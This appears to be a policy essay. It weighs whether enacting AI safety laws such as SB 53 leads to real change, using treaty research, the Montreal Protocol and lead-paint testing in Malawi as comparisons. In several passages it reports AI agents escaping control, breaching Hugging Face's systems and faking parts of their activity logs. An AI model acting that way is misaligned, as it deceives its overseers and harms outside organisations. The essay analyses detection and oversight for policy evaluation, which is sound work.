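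In the study's favour, its published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, proposed comparing treaties by policy area and by strength of enforcement before the team had seen the results. The comparison is still limited by the small number of treaties.

The study also found larger effects at signing than after ratification or entry into force. Poirier thinks the negotiations and the attention they attract may change governments more than the law does years later. If so, a signature is a better sign of progress than most of the AI cases suggest. But another explanation is that governments sign when they are already changing their policies for other reasons.

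### Which treaties get studied, and other objections

The 53 treaties are not a random sample, because researchers study treaties that interest them and that left usable data. This could bias the average in either direction. Obscure treaties that failed may never attract a study, which would make the average look too good. Researchers may also choose human rights treaties because they suspect that governments are ignoring them, which would make it look too bad.

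Differences in data may also explain part of trade's advantage. Governments record trade between thousands of pairs of countries every year, while torturers keep their work secret. Suppose, for illustration, that one treaty raises trade by 2%, with a standard error of half a percentage point, and another cuts torture by 20%, with a standard error of 20 points. The Z-statistics are 4 and 1, so the torture treaty's effect cannot be distinguished from noise, even though it may have done far more good. Poirier and Hoffman concede that treaties without measurable effects may have been "insufficiently studied" rather than useless.

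Countries also choose which treaties to join, which makes a treaty's effect harder to measure. In the 2000s, political scientists argued over whether International Monetary Fund rules against currency restrictions changed what governments did or attracted governments that would have followed them anyway. One side found that the apparent effect mostly reflected who had signed, while the other compared signatories with similar non-signatories and still found a substantial effect. Studies that don't account for this problem can overstate a treaty's success, and so can meta-analyses that include them.

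Some defenders of environmental treaties blame the treaties' poor record on the governments that joined them. The forest research centre CIFOR, for example, argues that governments have systematically obstructed well-designed agreements, including those from the 1992 Rio summit, to serve short-term national interests. That is probably true of several treaties, but a treaty that governments can obstruct without consequences has a gap in its design.

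A related objection is that a treaty's effects are distinct from those of the policies it recommends. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, a study of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, reports that many tobacco control policies have been shown to work in individual countries. Whether adopting a treaty was a good way to get countries to use them is a separate question. Similarly, independent testing might make AI models safer even if a declaration recommending it does not lead to any testing.

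For all these reasons, the study does not give a failure rate that a funder could apply to AI laws. It also covers treaties, which governments must carry out at home, whereas a statute such as SB 53 binds companies directly. Still, researchers looked for effects in five broad areas of international law and mostly could not find them. The best available evidence therefore does not support the assumption that a signed text usually works.

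### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

The average obscures at least one famous success, the Montreal Protocol. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the protocol in September 1987.

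Countries have since phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*. In a 2022 assessment for the United Nations, scientists expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. CFCs also trap heat, so phasing them out slowed global warming, which is why the environmental lawyer Durwood Zaelke titled an article *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice* (Zaelke, 2026).

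The treaty had several advantages:

- **Few producers.** A small number of chemical companies made nearly all CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of them.
- **Substitutes.** DuPont and its rivals could develop replacement chemicals and sell those instead, which made it easier for them to accept limits.
- **Trade measures.** Members had to restrict trade in the controlled substances with countries outside the treaty, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers.
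- **Funding.** Poorer countries got about ten extra years to comply, and from 1991 a fund financed by richer countries helped to pay for the switch.
- **Measurement.** Scientists could measure CFCs in the air without relying on what governments reported.

Punishment played a small part. When a country falls behind, the other members mostly help it catch up, and they suspend its treaty rights only in extreme cases. The trade measures that made it costly to stay out and the funding that reduced the cost of complying probably did more.

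In 2018, scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported measurements showing that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Official reports would not have revealed the increase, because countries had reported almost no production. Other researchers traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

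The Montreal Protocol, as signed in 1987, required countries only to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Under those terms, chlorine in the atmosphere would have kept rising. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban. Noémie Laurens of the Geneva Graduate Institute points out that the protocol was initially designed to phase out CFCs, and that research later showed other substances mattered too. The members then added those substances. A funder who counted the signing as a success would have been right in the end, but mostly because of work done afterwards.

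Nobody can say for certain what would have happened without the treaty. Some economists think that rich countries would have made the first cuts anyway, because their citizens feared skin cancer and could afford substitutes. But after the United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, world production eventually grew again as other uses expanded. The case that the treaty made a difference is strongest for poorer countries, where governments had less reason to act alone and received money to make cuts.

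Many other environmental treaties instruct their members to evaluate the treaty's effectiveness, partly to keep it on track (Selin and Selin 2026, *How to evaluate a global environmental agreement*). Self-evaluation is more useful when outsiders can check the results, as they can with CFCs.

### Buying paint in Malawi

Lead in paint permanently damages children's brains. Manufacturers add it in pigments, especially yellow and red ones, and in driers, which make paint dry faster. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP), a nonprofit, campaigns for countries to ban lead paint. Before it asks a government to act, it buys paint from ordinary shops and sends it to a laboratory to be tested for lead.

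LEEP's *Study Results* describes the start of its work in Malawi in November and December 2020. Its researchers worked with scientists at the University of Malawi, visited more than 20 shops in three cities and bought 23 cans of solvent-based paint from eight brands. An accredited American laboratory found that 57% of the paints contained more than 90 parts per million (ppm) of lead, the limit that the World Health Organization recommends. The highest level was 17,000 ppm. All six local brands exceeded the limit in some colours, while both brands imported from South Africa, which regulates lead paint, were within it.

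LEEP took these results to the Malawi Bureau of Standards, which committed to regulating lead paint and removing it from sale. The bureau then improved its testing laboratory and its auditing. Malawi has a mandatory standard that allows no lead in paint, but manufacturers also need to know how to make paint without it. LEEP identified lead-free pigments and driers, helped manufacturers find ways to import them, and offered free advice from a paint technologist.

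The regulation and the technical help probably reinforce each other. Our World in Data's *Many countries have eliminated lead from paint* points out that a manufacturer that pays to change its formula may fear losing customers to cheaper competitors, and that a rule that applies to all manufacturers removes this fear. It adds that lead-free paint need not cost more, so some manufacturers may not have known about the problem.

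In September 2023, LEEP and the bureau sampled paint again, buying 20 cans in Blantyre. The market share of brands selling lead paint had fallen from about 67% to 24%. LEEP's *Malawi follow-up study results* lists the reading for every can, so others can check the count.

| Measure | First study (2020–21) | Follow-up (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated market share of brands selling lead paint | 67% | 24% |
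| Same paints in both studies: lead detected (60 ppm or more) | 9 of 15 (60%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Same paints in both studies: above 90 ppm | 7 of 15 (47%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| All cans: above 90 ppm | 13 of 23 (57%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Highest reading | 17,000 ppm | 27,000 ppm |

The lower rows look much less impressive than the first because one company, Rainbow, had roughly 45% of the market. Its red paint contained 17,000 ppm of lead in the first study and no detectable lead in the second, and this change accounts for the whole fall in the market share of leaded paint. Five smaller brands still used lead, including Medal, which came from the same manufacturer as Rainbow. Of the five paints tested in both studies that still contained lead, four contained more than before, including a yellow paint that went from 760 to 9,600 ppm.

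LEEP's emphasis on market share is still reasonable, since a compliant can from a popular brand protects more children than one from a brand few people buy. LEEP also published a forecast of the law's effect on the paint itself and then checked it, which few advocacy groups do. In January 2022 it projected that non-compliance, weighted by market share, would be 53% lower in 2023, and the actual fall was about 64%.

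After the study, the maker of Medal said it had stopped using lead in that brand too, and three other brands publicly promised to do the same by mid-2024. LEEP planned to buy more paint to check whether the companies had made these changes.

### What the Malawi study cannot rule out

The study had no comparison country, so it cannot show that LEEP caused the change. Rainbow might have switched anyway, although the company thanks LEEP for drawing its attention to the problem. The study also cannot separate the effects of the regulator, the free technical help and the embarrassment of being caught, so funders cannot use the Malawi results to decide whether to pay for laws or for paint technologists.

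The samples were also small, with one can of each colour from each brand, so an unusual batch could change the result. The first study covered three cities and the second only one. LEEP estimated market shares from conversations with manufacturers and paint sellers because nobody had better data. It was also evaluating its own programme, together with the regulator that enforces the law. However, buying the cans from shops made it hard for manufacturers to send in clean samples.

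The 24% is the share of the whole market held by brands that sell at least some lead paint, not the share of Malawi's paint that contains lead. LEEP tested only solvent-based paint, which makes up roughly 30% to 65% of the residential paint sold in poorer countries, according to *Exposure to lead paint in low and middle income countries*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum. Water-based paint usually contains far less lead.

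Less lead in the paint sold in shops does not necessarily mean less lead in children's blood. Old paint stays on walls for years, and a presentation by Zimba on the Center for Global Development's website lists other sources of lead in Malawi, including battery recycling and mining. In the terms used for AI laws, LEEP measured an outcome, the change in what manufacturers sell. Measuring the impact would mean testing children's blood, which is possible but takes longer and costs more.

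LEEP has done many more first studies than follow-up studies. In its latest updates, it reports working in 40 countries. According to its *2024 in Review*, it completed first studies in seven countries that year, while follow-up studies were under way in three programmes. Some of the difference is due to timing, because a new programme has nothing to follow up yet.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

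The most important difference from AI is that people can sample paint and air as often as they like. If 15 cans of paint are too few, LEEP can buy 100 more. An AI funder cannot gather more data this way on a catastrophe that has not happened, and it would take about 300 years without one to rule out a yearly risk of 1% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Scientists also understood how lead damages children and how CFCs destroy ozone, so they knew that cutting lead and CFCs would reduce harm without waiting to measure brain damage or skin cancer. AI has no equivalent quantity that everyone agrees to reduce. The number of operations used in training is easy to state, but a larger model with good safeguards may be safer than a smaller one without them.

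Comparison groups are also harder to find for AI policy. Researchers who study treaties can compare dozens of countries that signed with dozens that did not, and LEEP could in principle compare Malawi with a neighbour. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they sell much the same models everywhere. If California's law makes a developer more careful, customers in Texas benefit too, which leaves no untreated group for comparison.

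Lead in paint is also easier to measure than risk from AI. LEEP can buy paint without the manufacturer's permission. Outsiders can buy access to a released AI model, but they could not see the internal testing during which the Hugging Face breach happened. A lead level of 90 ppm meant the same thing in 2020 as in 2023, whereas a test that was demanding for the models of 2024 may be too easy for those of 2026. AI agents can also interfere with their own measurement, as OpenAI's agents did when they faked parts of their activity logs.

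## Where the cases failed, and whether passage is still worth counting

LEEP could check its results by going back to Malawi and buying more paint. For the AI policies, the nearest equivalent is to count how many of the eight steps from a bill to lower risk each one had completed by December 2026. The pledges and institutes were not enacted, so their places in the table are approximate.

| Event people celebrated | Furthest step reached | Where it stopped | Main cause |
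|---|---|---|---|
| California's legislature passes SB 1047, August 2024 | 1: passage | The governor's desk | Veto |
| New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act, June 2025 | 2: signature, of a rewritten text | Duties start in January 2027, without the release ban | Dilution, delay |
| Newsom signs SB 53, September 2025 | 6, in part: companies publish frameworks | Officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach | Scope, weak enforcement powers |
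| Biden signs his executive order, October 2023 | 3: the reporting duty was in force | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | New government |
| The US opens its AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | 7, in part: OpenAI fixed two flaws | The administration stopped the reports on models in June 2026 | New government, missing capacity, no binding duty |
| The UK opens its institute, November 2023 | 7, in part: developers list flaws it found | It cannot order a company to do anything | No binding duty |
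| EU negotiators agree on the AI Act, December 2023 | 6, in part: developers answer formal requests | No fine yet; high-risk duties postponed | Delay, missing capacity |
| Companies sign the Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 6, in part: 12 of 20 publish frameworks | Eight companies, and the shared risk thresholds | No binding duty |
| New York's council passes Local Law 144, November 2021 | 6, in part: 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit | Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered | Scope, weak enforcement |
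| Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 8: scientists expect the ozone layer to recover | It has not stopped | – |
| Malawi's regulator commits to act on lead paint | 7: the biggest brand removed the lead | Five smaller brands still used lead in 2023 | Incomplete compliance |

The AI policies failed at so many different points that guarding against one kind of failure, such as a veto, would have prevented few of the others. The order of the steps also matters less than one might expect. Both institutes got developers to fix specific flaws without a statute behind them, while nobody outside the companies can yet identify a change at a lab that SB 53 caused.

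### What a careful reader could have seen on the day

Delay was the easiest cause to spot because the dates are written into the law. Readers of the AI Act could see in 2024 that the Commission would have to wait two years before fining a model developer. The Seoul commitments were just as plainly non-binding. Weak enforcement took a little more reading to find. Local Law 144 sets a first fine of at most $500 and does not mention inspections, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand a company's records.

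The gap in SB 53's scope was also visible in the text, but readers could find it only by testing the definition against a hypothetical incident. The legislature's own list of catastrophic risks includes a cyberattack by a model acting alone and a model's escape from its developer, and a small version of either would have revealed the gap.

Critics of the act pointed to real losses, but none of them explains why the state received no report of the breach. On the evening Newsom signed the act, Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* listed what the act had dropped from SB 1047, including annual audits and a duty to disclose testing details.

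Some of the missing capacity was visible in advance. Congress's small budget for the American institute was public, and New York's council left a city department to decide which software was covered. But no one reading the AI Act's August 2025 deadline for the scientific panel could have known that the Commission would appoint the panel ten months late.

Forecasters can estimate the odds of a veto or an election result, even though the text of a bill doesn't show either. SB 1047 passed the Assembly with six votes fewer than it needed to override a veto. Biden signed his executive order a year before an election, and any successor could cancel it.

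The hardest failure to foresee is a legislature weakening a law it has enacted. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC, a privacy and civil liberties group, said the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

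All this is easier to say in hindsight, and some predicted defects have not mattered so far. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly on the grounds that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, but the first serious breach came from one of the largest developers. A funder who lowered a law's rating for every criticism made at the time would undervalue most laws.

### Six likely steps, one unlikely result

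Even a policy with no obvious defect can fail, because so many people have to do their part. Pressman and Wildavsky argue this in *Implementation* (third edition, 1984; first published 1973), a study of a federal programme in Oakland, California. The Economic Development Administration was to pay for public works that would create jobs for unemployed residents, but the programme disappointed nearly everyone. *The EDA in Oakland*, a later look back at the book, explains that Pressman and Wildavsky blamed "the complexity of joint action", meaning that officials needed approvals from many participants and had to keep each agreement alive after reaching it.

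Six of the eight steps remain after a governor or president signs a bill. Suppose each has an 80% chance of going well, independent of the others. The chance that all six go well is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%. To raise that to 50%, each step would need about an 89% chance. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 agreements in Oakland, and at 80% each, the chance of getting all 70 is about one in six million.

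That last figure is far too low, since many federal programmes work. Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that officials who fail at a step can try again, and that success at one step can make the next more likely. If each try has an 80% chance, two tries both fail only 4% of the time, so each step has a 96% chance of success and all six together have about 78%. Based on this mathematics, she also suggested that people who want a policy carried out could ask for several approvals in one package, build early support that draws in others, or shrink the policy so that it needs less agreement.

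The AI cases contain examples of these tactics. New York's rewritten RAISE Act, for instance, puts a new office, its powers and its funding in one text. Wiener tried again after the veto and got a law a year later. But he succeeded by narrowing the policy, including its definition of an incident, which gave the second bill a better chance of passing but made it less valuable as law.

A second try also helps less if the same person can refuse again for the same reason. If it has only a 40% chance after a first refusal, each step succeeds 88% of the time and all six succeed 46% of the time. Trying again also takes time, about two years for mandatory audits.

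Every result built on the 80% figure depends on an assumption. In *Improbable Implementation* (1989), Alexander examined both versions of the argument and found no empirical basis for the probabilities. He concluded that the model fits only one special case of how governments carry out programmes, and that success may require organisations to depend on one another. Bowen's point about persistence still holds despite his criticism. An advocacy grant that ends when the governor signs the bill funds one attempt at the early steps and none at the later ones.

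### The case for counting enactment

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about 12% (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). If an enacted law has a 26% chance of completing the remaining steps, a newly introduced bill has about a 3% chance, so enactment raises the chance of success almost ninefold. Few of those bills concerned catastrophic risk, and the 26% is only an illustration, but the comparison shows how enactment can greatly improve a bill's chances and still leave it more likely to fail than succeed.

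Defenders of enactment as a milestone usually argue that even a weak or badly drafted law does useful things, starting with giving later legislators something to build on. Laws in the American states are good evidence for this. Dunne (2026) thinks those of California, New York and Illinois look intentionally coordinated, with shared definitions. California required transparency, New York combined incident reports with an oversight office, and Illinois added audits. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of the same emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks.

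But the pattern has not spread everywhere. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia wrote a bill with SB 53's thresholds and its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill", and that the bill died in the senate. Fiefia plans to bring it back.

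Legislators can also weaken a law by amending it, as Colorado did. Members of the Montreal Protocol strengthened it because they kept receiving measurements that showed the first targets were too low. Even a failed bill can serve as a base for later laws. Senator Scott Wiener built SB 53 on a bill that had failed and on the recommendations of Newsom's experts, as he acknowledged in his July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. If failed bills can do this too, a funder should give enactment only part of the credit for the laws that follow.

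Some also argue that companies adjust before a law binds them. Some New York employers stopped using hiring software, and Poirier and Hoffman's colleagues found larger effects when governments signed treaties than when the treaties took effect. But a year after the EU began requiring companies to publish a summary of their training data, more than 30 had neither published one nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. The only documented early changes are published papers and withdrawn products. No developer is known to have tested a model for longer or secured it better because of a law that did not yet apply.

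The main defense of SB 53 is that disclosure produces evidence. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in ineffective rules, and governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. A transparency law is supposed to ease the dilemma by collecting facts for the next law. California's first year modestly supports this argument. Companies published their frameworks, but the most informative number about escaped agents, more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI, came from the attorney general's investigation. In New York City, the employers who published audits had almost uniformly good results, probably because those with bad results did not publish them. Disclosure duties seem to work best when an official can follow up with questions, as the AI Office did in August.

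Finally, a law may change what powerful companies are willing to say in public. On 22 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face breach closely fits that description, although a duty to monitor would not by itself require developers to report what they found to the state.

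Engadget calls the request a "surprising 180". Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* more cautiously describes a change of emphasis, because OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom asked for harmonised rules and never named SB 53. The request came a month after OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack, which suggests that the breach influenced the company more than the law did. Still, SB 53 gave OpenAI a specific text to propose amending, and others can check whether OpenAI supports the amendment when the legislature votes.

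### The case against

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he feared it would give the public "a false sense of security". The same worry applies to the law he signed, which he had promoted as cutting-edge, as Pho (2026) notes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. False reassurance can do direct harm. For example, an engineer who trusted what Winshell calls an illusion of whistleblower protection might speak up and only then learn that the act does not cover her.

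The reaction to the Hugging Face breach is evidence that SB 53 had not given officials a false sense of security. The Assembly held a hearing within a month, and by mid-September Newsom had signed two laws and an executive order. But officials knew about the attack because Hugging Face had disclosed it. If agents had escaped and harmed nobody, most of the act's definition of a reportable incident would not have required a report to the state, and officials could easily have taken the lack of one as good news.

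Another objection is that early laws use up political attention and goodwill that advocates will need later. Anton Leicht, a doctoral researcher who also worked at the think tank KIRA, raised it in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (December 2024). Leicht looked back at two years of advocacy and found little that seemed likely to last. SB 1047 had failed and left behind an organised opposition. Biden's executive order was in danger. The AI Act had passed, but it had used up a lot of goodwill and its reach was doubtful. Only Britain, where Labour had mostly upheld the Conservatives' commitments, looked like an exception.

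Leicht blamed the timing, because a rule against a future danger imposes costs at once and benefits nobody for years, which makes it unpopular. To win support, advocates describe alarming scenarios, and officials remember the scenarios better than the caveats. He thought this had already happened with AI and biological weapons, where advocates lost credibility when evidence suggested that the current risk was limited. Advocates also made enemies of their allies' opponents, especially in Europe, where they defended the whole AI Act to save the part about general-purpose models. He thought they should have put more effort into institutions such as the AI safety institutes, which had built expertise while largely avoiding party politics.

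He was right about the executive order, which Trump revoked seven weeks later. He was also right that the opposition would return. The administration has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and helped stop Fiefia's bill. But the opposition has also lost some large fights. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Just over a year later, California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws on frontier developers. Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act ten days before Hugging Face disclosed its breach, so the breach cannot explain that act. These state laws are evidence against the idea that early advocacy had exhausted legislators' goodwill.

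The American institute has held up worst of Leicht's examples. In 2026 the White House forced out a director after four days and stopped the reports. Leicht did warn that the institutes were vulnerable, and his advice to fund them and write them into law looks sound now that Congress has done neither on the scale the work requires. The British institute still fits his description.

Leicht's case for waiting assumed that AI risk would grow fairly smoothly, so that warning shots would come before a catastrophe. He conceded that the case would be less persuasive if risk jumped too suddenly for warning shots to come first. Events so far fit his assumption, since OpenAI itself called the July attack a warning shot. The attack also drew public attention without advocates having to use up goodwill, as he had expected smaller harms to do. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,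 2026) reports an NBC exit poll after the midterms in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, though some may have been thinking only of data centres. Even so, the next Congress opens with Democratic majorities in both chambers and more interest in AI than the last one had. Leicht doubted that two years of advocacy had made comprehensive safety legislation much likelier by 2028, and three transparency laws are not enough to show whether he was wrong.

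### When a weak law blocks a stronger one

The most serious objection to counting enactment is that a weak law can prevent a better one. The best evidence comes from New York, where the legislature passed a ban on dangerous releases in June 2025. California then enacted SB 53 without such a ban, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December with amendments. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) shows that these moved it closer to the Californian text. Without SB 53, Hochul would have had no milder law ready to copy, but she might have vetoed the bill or cut it further, so nobody can say that SB 53 caused New York to lose its ban. Illinois, however, took the same template and added to it.

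A federal law could block stronger rules much more completely, because Congress can override the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 House draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. In response, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. In July its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations. Broadband Breakfast reports that one clause would stop states from adding to developers' duties to disclose risks, undergo outside audits and report incidents. If Congress had enacted it, California might have been unable to widen its definition of an incident, the change most clearly needed after the Hugging Face case.

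On 19 November Trahan proposed floor preemption instead, under which any state law more protective than the federal one would survive. She has published only a summary of the new text. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, while CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, wants one consistent standard. Fiefia told the same panel that three years "is a lifetime in AI".

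A floor could lead to disputes over whether a state law is more protective, for example if a state required more incident reports but set smaller fines. Even so, the two versions would have nearly opposite effects on what California and Illinois could do next, and a funder who counts bills passed would record the same success for either.

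## Which later indicators track real change

A federal law that allows stronger state rules and one that forbids them each add one to a count of bills passed, so a funder has to look at what happens after the vote to tell them apart. Later-stage indicators are measurable signs, after enactment, that officials are carrying out a policy or that companies are changing their conduct. The cases suggest eight such indicators. Each needs a denominator, because a company's disclosure of 27 incidents, for example, means little without the total number that occurred.

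| Indicator | What to count, and out of what | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|
| Authority capacity | Budget and filled technical posts, out of what the duties require; months with a permanent head; developers that give access to unreleased models, out of all frontier developers | Budgets, staff lists, testing agreements |
| Coverage | Known incidents that the law requires a developer to report, out of all known incidents | The law's definitions, applied to a public list |
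| Disclosure | Incidents a developer has made public, out of those it knows about | Its publications, and its answers to investigators or auditors |
| Detection | Incidents the developer noticed before anyone else did, out of all known incidents; days until the state knew | Incident reports, victims' accounts |
| Enforcement | Breaches that outsiders documented and the authority resolved within six months, out of all that outsiders documented | Audits, complaints, published decisions |
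| Outside compliance checks | Companies that passed an outsider's check, out of all companies the law covers | Researchers, auditors, evaluators |
| Changed decisions | Launches and training runs that a developer delayed, altered or stopped because of the law, out of all in the period | Dated internal records, evaluators with access |
| Survival | Duties still in force and staffed two years after a change of government, out of those in force before | Statutes, budgets, published work |

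### How far one indicator should move a belief

An indicator is useful if it appears more often after laws that change conduct than after laws that don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of enacted laws change what developers do, and that an indicator appears after 80% of those laws and 30% of the rest. Out of 100 laws, the indicator would appear after 16 of the 20 that change conduct and 24 of the 80 that don't. Seeing it should therefore raise a funder's confidence that a law changed conduct from 20% to 40% (16 of 40 laws). Its absence should lower that confidence from 20% to about 7% (4 of 60 laws).

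So even after a favorable result on a fairly good indicator, the law is more likely to have failed than worked. A favorable result on a second, equally good indicator would raise the probability that it worked from 40% to 64%, but only if the two indicators vary independently among laws that worked and among laws that failed. Often they don't. For example, an authority with plenty of staff also tends to answer complaints quickly, so seeing both raises the probability by less than this calculation suggests.

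The result depends heavily on how common the indicator is. The next table keeps the 20% starting point and uses made-up figures for two other indicators.

| Indicator | Appears after laws that change conduct | Appears after other laws | Confidence if it appears | Confidence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 80% | 30% | 40% | 7% |
| Companies publish safety frameworks | 95% | 85% | 22% | 8% |
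| The authority makes a company withdraw a model | 10% | 0.5% | 83% | 18% |

The largest developers were already publishing frameworks before SB 53, so their continued publication is only weak evidence that the law changed anything. A large developer failing to publish one would be a bad sign. Regulators seldom force withdrawals even under laws that work, so a forced withdrawal should be strong evidence that a law is having an effect, but a funder should learn almost nothing from a year without one.

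### Capacity

Funding is easy to measure, and it predicted fairly well which institute would keep publishing. CAISI had about 18% of the minimum budget that IFP thought its assigned work required. The British institute, which had several times as much money as CAISI, kept publishing after CAISI's reports stopped.

Access to models was a worse indicator. CAISI's reports stopped a month after it announced that more than twice as many developers were giving it access, so a funder who watched only access would have been most optimistic just before the decline. Watching leadership would have warned the funder in time, because the White House had forced out a director in April. But it would have raised a false alarm in Britain, where the institute has had an interim director since September 2025 and has kept working.

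The denominator, what an authority needs, is also uncertain because it has to be estimated, and the people who make these estimates often want the authority to be bigger. Even a well-staffed office can have no influence, as when the president's advisers decided what to do about Anthropic's Mythos and the testers who had examined it had no part in the decision.

### What a law covers, and what companies disclose

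One can measure coverage by checking, for each incident on a list of known incidents, whether the law would have required the developer to report it. California's officials concluded that SB 53 did not require a report of the Hugging Face breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the EU's Act did, and notes that OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach. The paper also warns that the Act may not cover the next incident, so this one case does not prove that the Act's definition of a reportable incident is good.

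A funder can run this test before a bill passes, which is its main advantage over the other seven. The funder writes 20 plausible incidents, including several escapes that hurt nobody, and asks two lawyers which ones the draft would cover. A few days of this work in 2025 would probably have exposed the gap in SB 53. The test can now use reported incidents too. IBTimes UK lists alleged ones involving the RubyGems code repository, the Wikimedia Foundation, Australian government websites and OpenAI's own research systems, and mentions no deaths or injuries in any of them. SB 53 would most likely cover only those in which the agents deceived OpenAI, and only if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

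High coverage is not always better. A law that made companies report every crashed test would cover everything, but it would send the responsible office more reports than it could read.

The disclosure ratio measures how much a company tells the public of what it knows. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by the time of the lawsuit and had told the attorney general's office of more than 80, which would put the ratio under 34%. No court has tested these allegations. The two numbers also may not count the same thing, because OpenAI could have described several losses of control in one public report.

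NPR adds that, according to the state, 80 is also more than outside researchers had found on their own. So nobody outside the company could have calculated the ratio without the state's investigation. The main practical problem with this indicator is that a secretive company would withhold the denominator, and outsiders can't calculate the ratio if the law gives no official the power to ask for it.

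The ratio can also reward a company for not looking. Imagine two laboratories whose agents each escape 80 times in a year:

- Laboratory A notices all 80 escapes and publishes 27, for a ratio of 34%.
- Laboratory B has poor monitoring, notices ten and publishes nine, for a ratio of 90%.

Laboratory B looks far more open, yet the public hears about a third as many escapes from it, and nobody noticed 70 of its escapes. A disclosure ratio is useful only alongside evidence of how well the company monitors its agents.

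### Why a rising count may be good news

A count of incidents can't replace the ratios, because it depends on both how many incidents occur and how many come to light. Suppose AI agents escape 40 times in the year before a law, and companies report ten of the escapes. The next year, the law makes laboratories more careful and more willing to report, so agents escape 20 times and companies report 15. The official count rises by half even though the number of escapes has halved.

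OpenAI's public tally of incidents grew in September 2026, when it disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, as CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* reported. The increase could mean that its agents were getting worse, that its staff were searching old logs harder, or that it had become more willing to publish, and probably more than one of these was true.

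Real incidents may well increase too. Ziosi and the rest of the Carnegie team expect them to become more frequent and more consequential as AI systems improve. A law could then be working even while incidents increased, as long as they increased more slowly than they would have without it, but no one can observe that difference directly.

Counting escapes per thousand test runs is more informative than counting the total, because a laboratory that runs ten times as many agents will have more escapes at the same level of care. Only the developers know how many tests they run, so a regulator would have to require them to report it. It also helps to count separately the escapes that reach another organisation's computers, which are harder for companies to hide because the victims can report them.

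### Who noticed, and when

The July breach is the worst result so far on detection. Hugging Face's reconstruction, as IBTimes UK describes it, covers about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on about 13 or 14 July, and OpenAI did not announce that the agents were its own until 21 July, according to Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker*. A group of state attorneys general wrote in a letter of 4 August, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), that OpenAI had not known its agent was loose until Hugging Face independently caught the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

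California officials learned whose agents these were about 12 days after the first recorded action, from the same announcement as everybody else. The attorney general's investigation brought out the scale of the problem only after roughly four months, judging by his complaint of 16 November, which describes OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control as recent.

The duties that did apply to the breach fell on the victim. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* explains that data breach law still binds a hacked company even if no human carried out the attack, but that it is less clear who is responsible for what the agent did. A system that relies on victims to report escapes will miss those that have no victim and those whose victims are less alert than Hugging Face.

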